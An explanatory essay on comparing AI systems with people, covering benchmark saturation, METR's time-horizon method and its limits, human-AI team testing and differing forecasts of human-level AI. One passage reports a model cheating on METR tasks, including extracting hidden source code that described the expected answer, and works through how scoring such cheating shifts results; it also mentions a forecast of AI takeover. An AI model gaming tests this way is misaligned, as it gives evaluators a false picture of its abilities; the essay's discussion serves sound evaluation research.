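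Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of this formula, partly because many benchmarks have no human baseline or measure it inconsistently. Suppose experts get 60% on a test and the five best models get between 70% and 90%. The test can probably still rank the models, even though all five outscore the experts. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

### People as the ruler

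METR introduced another way to compare systems with people, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, then finds the difficulty at which a model starts to fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, its length is

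$$(1\times2\times4)^{1/3}=2\text{ hours}.$$

The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

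Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, and 4 hours is six times as long as 40 minutes, so

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 6}\approx0.77.$$

That is enough to predict how the model will do on tasks of any length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 38 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 92% |
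| 40 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it, but no length marks the point where a model becomes human-level. A horizon can keep rising for as long as METR has harder tasks. METR also leaves out the times of people who fail, so the curve doesn't show whether a 50% success rate is better or worse than a typical professional would achieve.

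A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 4-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

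The original paper estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. In January, after revising its tasks, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

### Where the ruler runs out

METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. In early 2026, the leading models began to solve some of the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

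METR (2026) had already stressed that the true figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, which it estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, could be as low as 1 hour 49 minutes or as high as 20 hours 25 minutes. By May, it was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still few. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of the length that mattered most, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. A company could therefore get a higher horizon without improving its model much at anything else.

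Longer tasks are also expensive to time. At $100 an hour, paying three professionals to each do a month-long task full-time would cost about $48,000, and METR would learn less if one of them gave up. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and relies on experts' estimates or on how long the task took during quality checks. As tasks get longer, METR's measurements may depend more on estimated times.

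Cheating also makes systems harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

A made-up example shows how much the scoring can matter. Suppose a model solves 25% of its 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on another 25% and fails the rest. Assume the slope of the curve stays the same.

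| How METR scores the cheating | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 25% | About 4 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 33% | About 6.5 hours |
| As success | 50% | 16 hours |

None of these is clearly the right answer. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task, or may have found an easier way to get the reward. A safety researcher might also find the ability to uncover the hidden answer worrying in itself.

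The scale's units may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of very fast growth in time horizons could partly reflect models passing through this easier range.

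METR has since added other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the updated plot includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring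 philosophical arguments. For work like this, human performance is still a standard that models haven't reached, provided we trust the people who judge the results.

### From test tasks to real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task, few penalize mistakes, and none requires working with or against other agents. METR acknowledges most of the problems with the tasks. It also thinks the times it recorded for people are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

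These objections count more against the size of a horizon than against its rate of growth. If METR's people take $c$ times as long as ordinary professionals on every task, every horizon is $c$ times too long, but the growth from one model to the next is unaffected:

$$\frac{c\,h_2}{c\,h_1}=\frac{h_2}{h_1}.$$

The rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. That is possible, since knowing a project well may save a professional a few minutes on a short task and weeks on a long one.

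AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which can be used to test whether the growth carries over. Naam's main claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that it doesn't. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer. METR had expected a difference of at most about tenfold, because an expert can often work much faster than a skilled newcomer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicted.

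That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's through the middle of each range gives very rough horizons for both months.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
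|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. The calculation uses only two points and relies on extrapolation, especially for the 80% row, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But it suggests that Naam and the people who see rapid progress could both be right, each about the success rate they have chosen.

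Performance also varies too much between tasks for an average, or any other single number of human hours, to describe it. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing some of the code that serves models to users.

### Testing people and systems together

In practice, most systems work with people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should therefore measure how much a person and an AI can achieve together, not only whether the AI beats the person. They worry that testing AI on its own encourages companies to replace workers and neglect abilities such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty.

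Ranking systems by their accuracy alone doesn't always show which will work best with a person. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time but makes scattered mistakes, and a person catches a tenth of them. Together they are right 91% of the time. Another system is right only 85% of the time, but all its mistakes are in one recognisable kind of case, which the person handles correctly 80% of the time. Together they are right 97% of the time.

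Kulveit and colleagues propose an experiment in which people and AI would work on real software problems separately, together in real time, or by taking turns. Researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, how often people rightly accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions, and whether people afterwards did better or worse on similar problems on their own.

Such tests are slow and expensive, and people vary a lot, especially in their skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve full tests for systems close to release and use cheaper checks before that, including AI models that simulate users. They accept that simulated users probably show too little tiredness and bias. They would also keep testing AI alone, since a self-driving car, for example, has to be safe by itself.

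Developers already test people and models together when they measure whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, because testing the model alone could greatly underestimate the danger. Team tests could also measure supervision directly, by recording how many of a system's mistakes a reviewer catches and how long the reviewer stays attentive. But they would be the wrong test for dangers that don't need a human partner, such as a system that carries out cyberattacks by itself.

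### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of human-level AI have all these problems of definition too. Two people can agree about every fact and still give dates years apart because they mean different things by "human-level".

If a horizon doubles every $d$ months, the time it takes to grow from $h$ to a target $H$ is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}.$$

Suppose models now succeed half the time on METR's 16-hour tasks, and forecasters want to know when models will manage 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. The table uses METR's fivefold difference between 50% and 80% horizons and Naam's 33-fold difference between METR's tasks and real ones.

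| What counts as managing month-long tasks | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's tasks | 13 months | 23 months |
| 80% success on METR's tasks | 23 months | 40 months |
| 80% success on real research tasks | 43 months | 75 months |

Changing only the definition moves the date by two and a half years at the faster pace. Changing only the pace moves it by 10 to 32 months, depending on the definition. Either pace could change. If the difference between test tasks and real work is growing, as Naam believes, the date in the last row is too early. If AI speeds up its own development, all the dates may be too late.

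Actual forecasts differ in the same two ways. Many people revised theirs in November 2026, after METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was already roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario AI 2027. He now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that even among people who worry about such risks, most think the extreme ones are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

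The blogger thezvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss AI timelines often mean different events. The AI Futures Project distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Possible takeover by AI systems | Within 6 to 12 months of November 2026, at the current pace |
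| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| thezvi | AI that fully automates AI research | Less than 50% likely in 2027, but its absence by the end of 2028 would be surprising |
| Matthew Barnett (2025) | AI better than any mathematician at proving theorems | 3 in 5 by the end of 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel (2025) | AI that learns on the job as people do | Another 5 to 10 years |

Only some of this spread is disagreement. The AI Futures Project thinks the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 is above 50%, and thezvi thinks it is somewhat below. Both read the same METR report and are predicting the same event in the same year, so they do disagree, though only slightly.

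Barnett's and Patel's dates are years apart but don't conflict, because they concern different abilities. Kokotajlo's date for an intelligence explosion and Patel's for AI that learns as people do could also both be right, because an intelligence explosion doesn't by definition require that kind of learning. But Patel doubts that AI could automate the research needed for an intelligence explosion without it, and agreeing on definitions wouldn't settle that disagreement with Kokotajlo.
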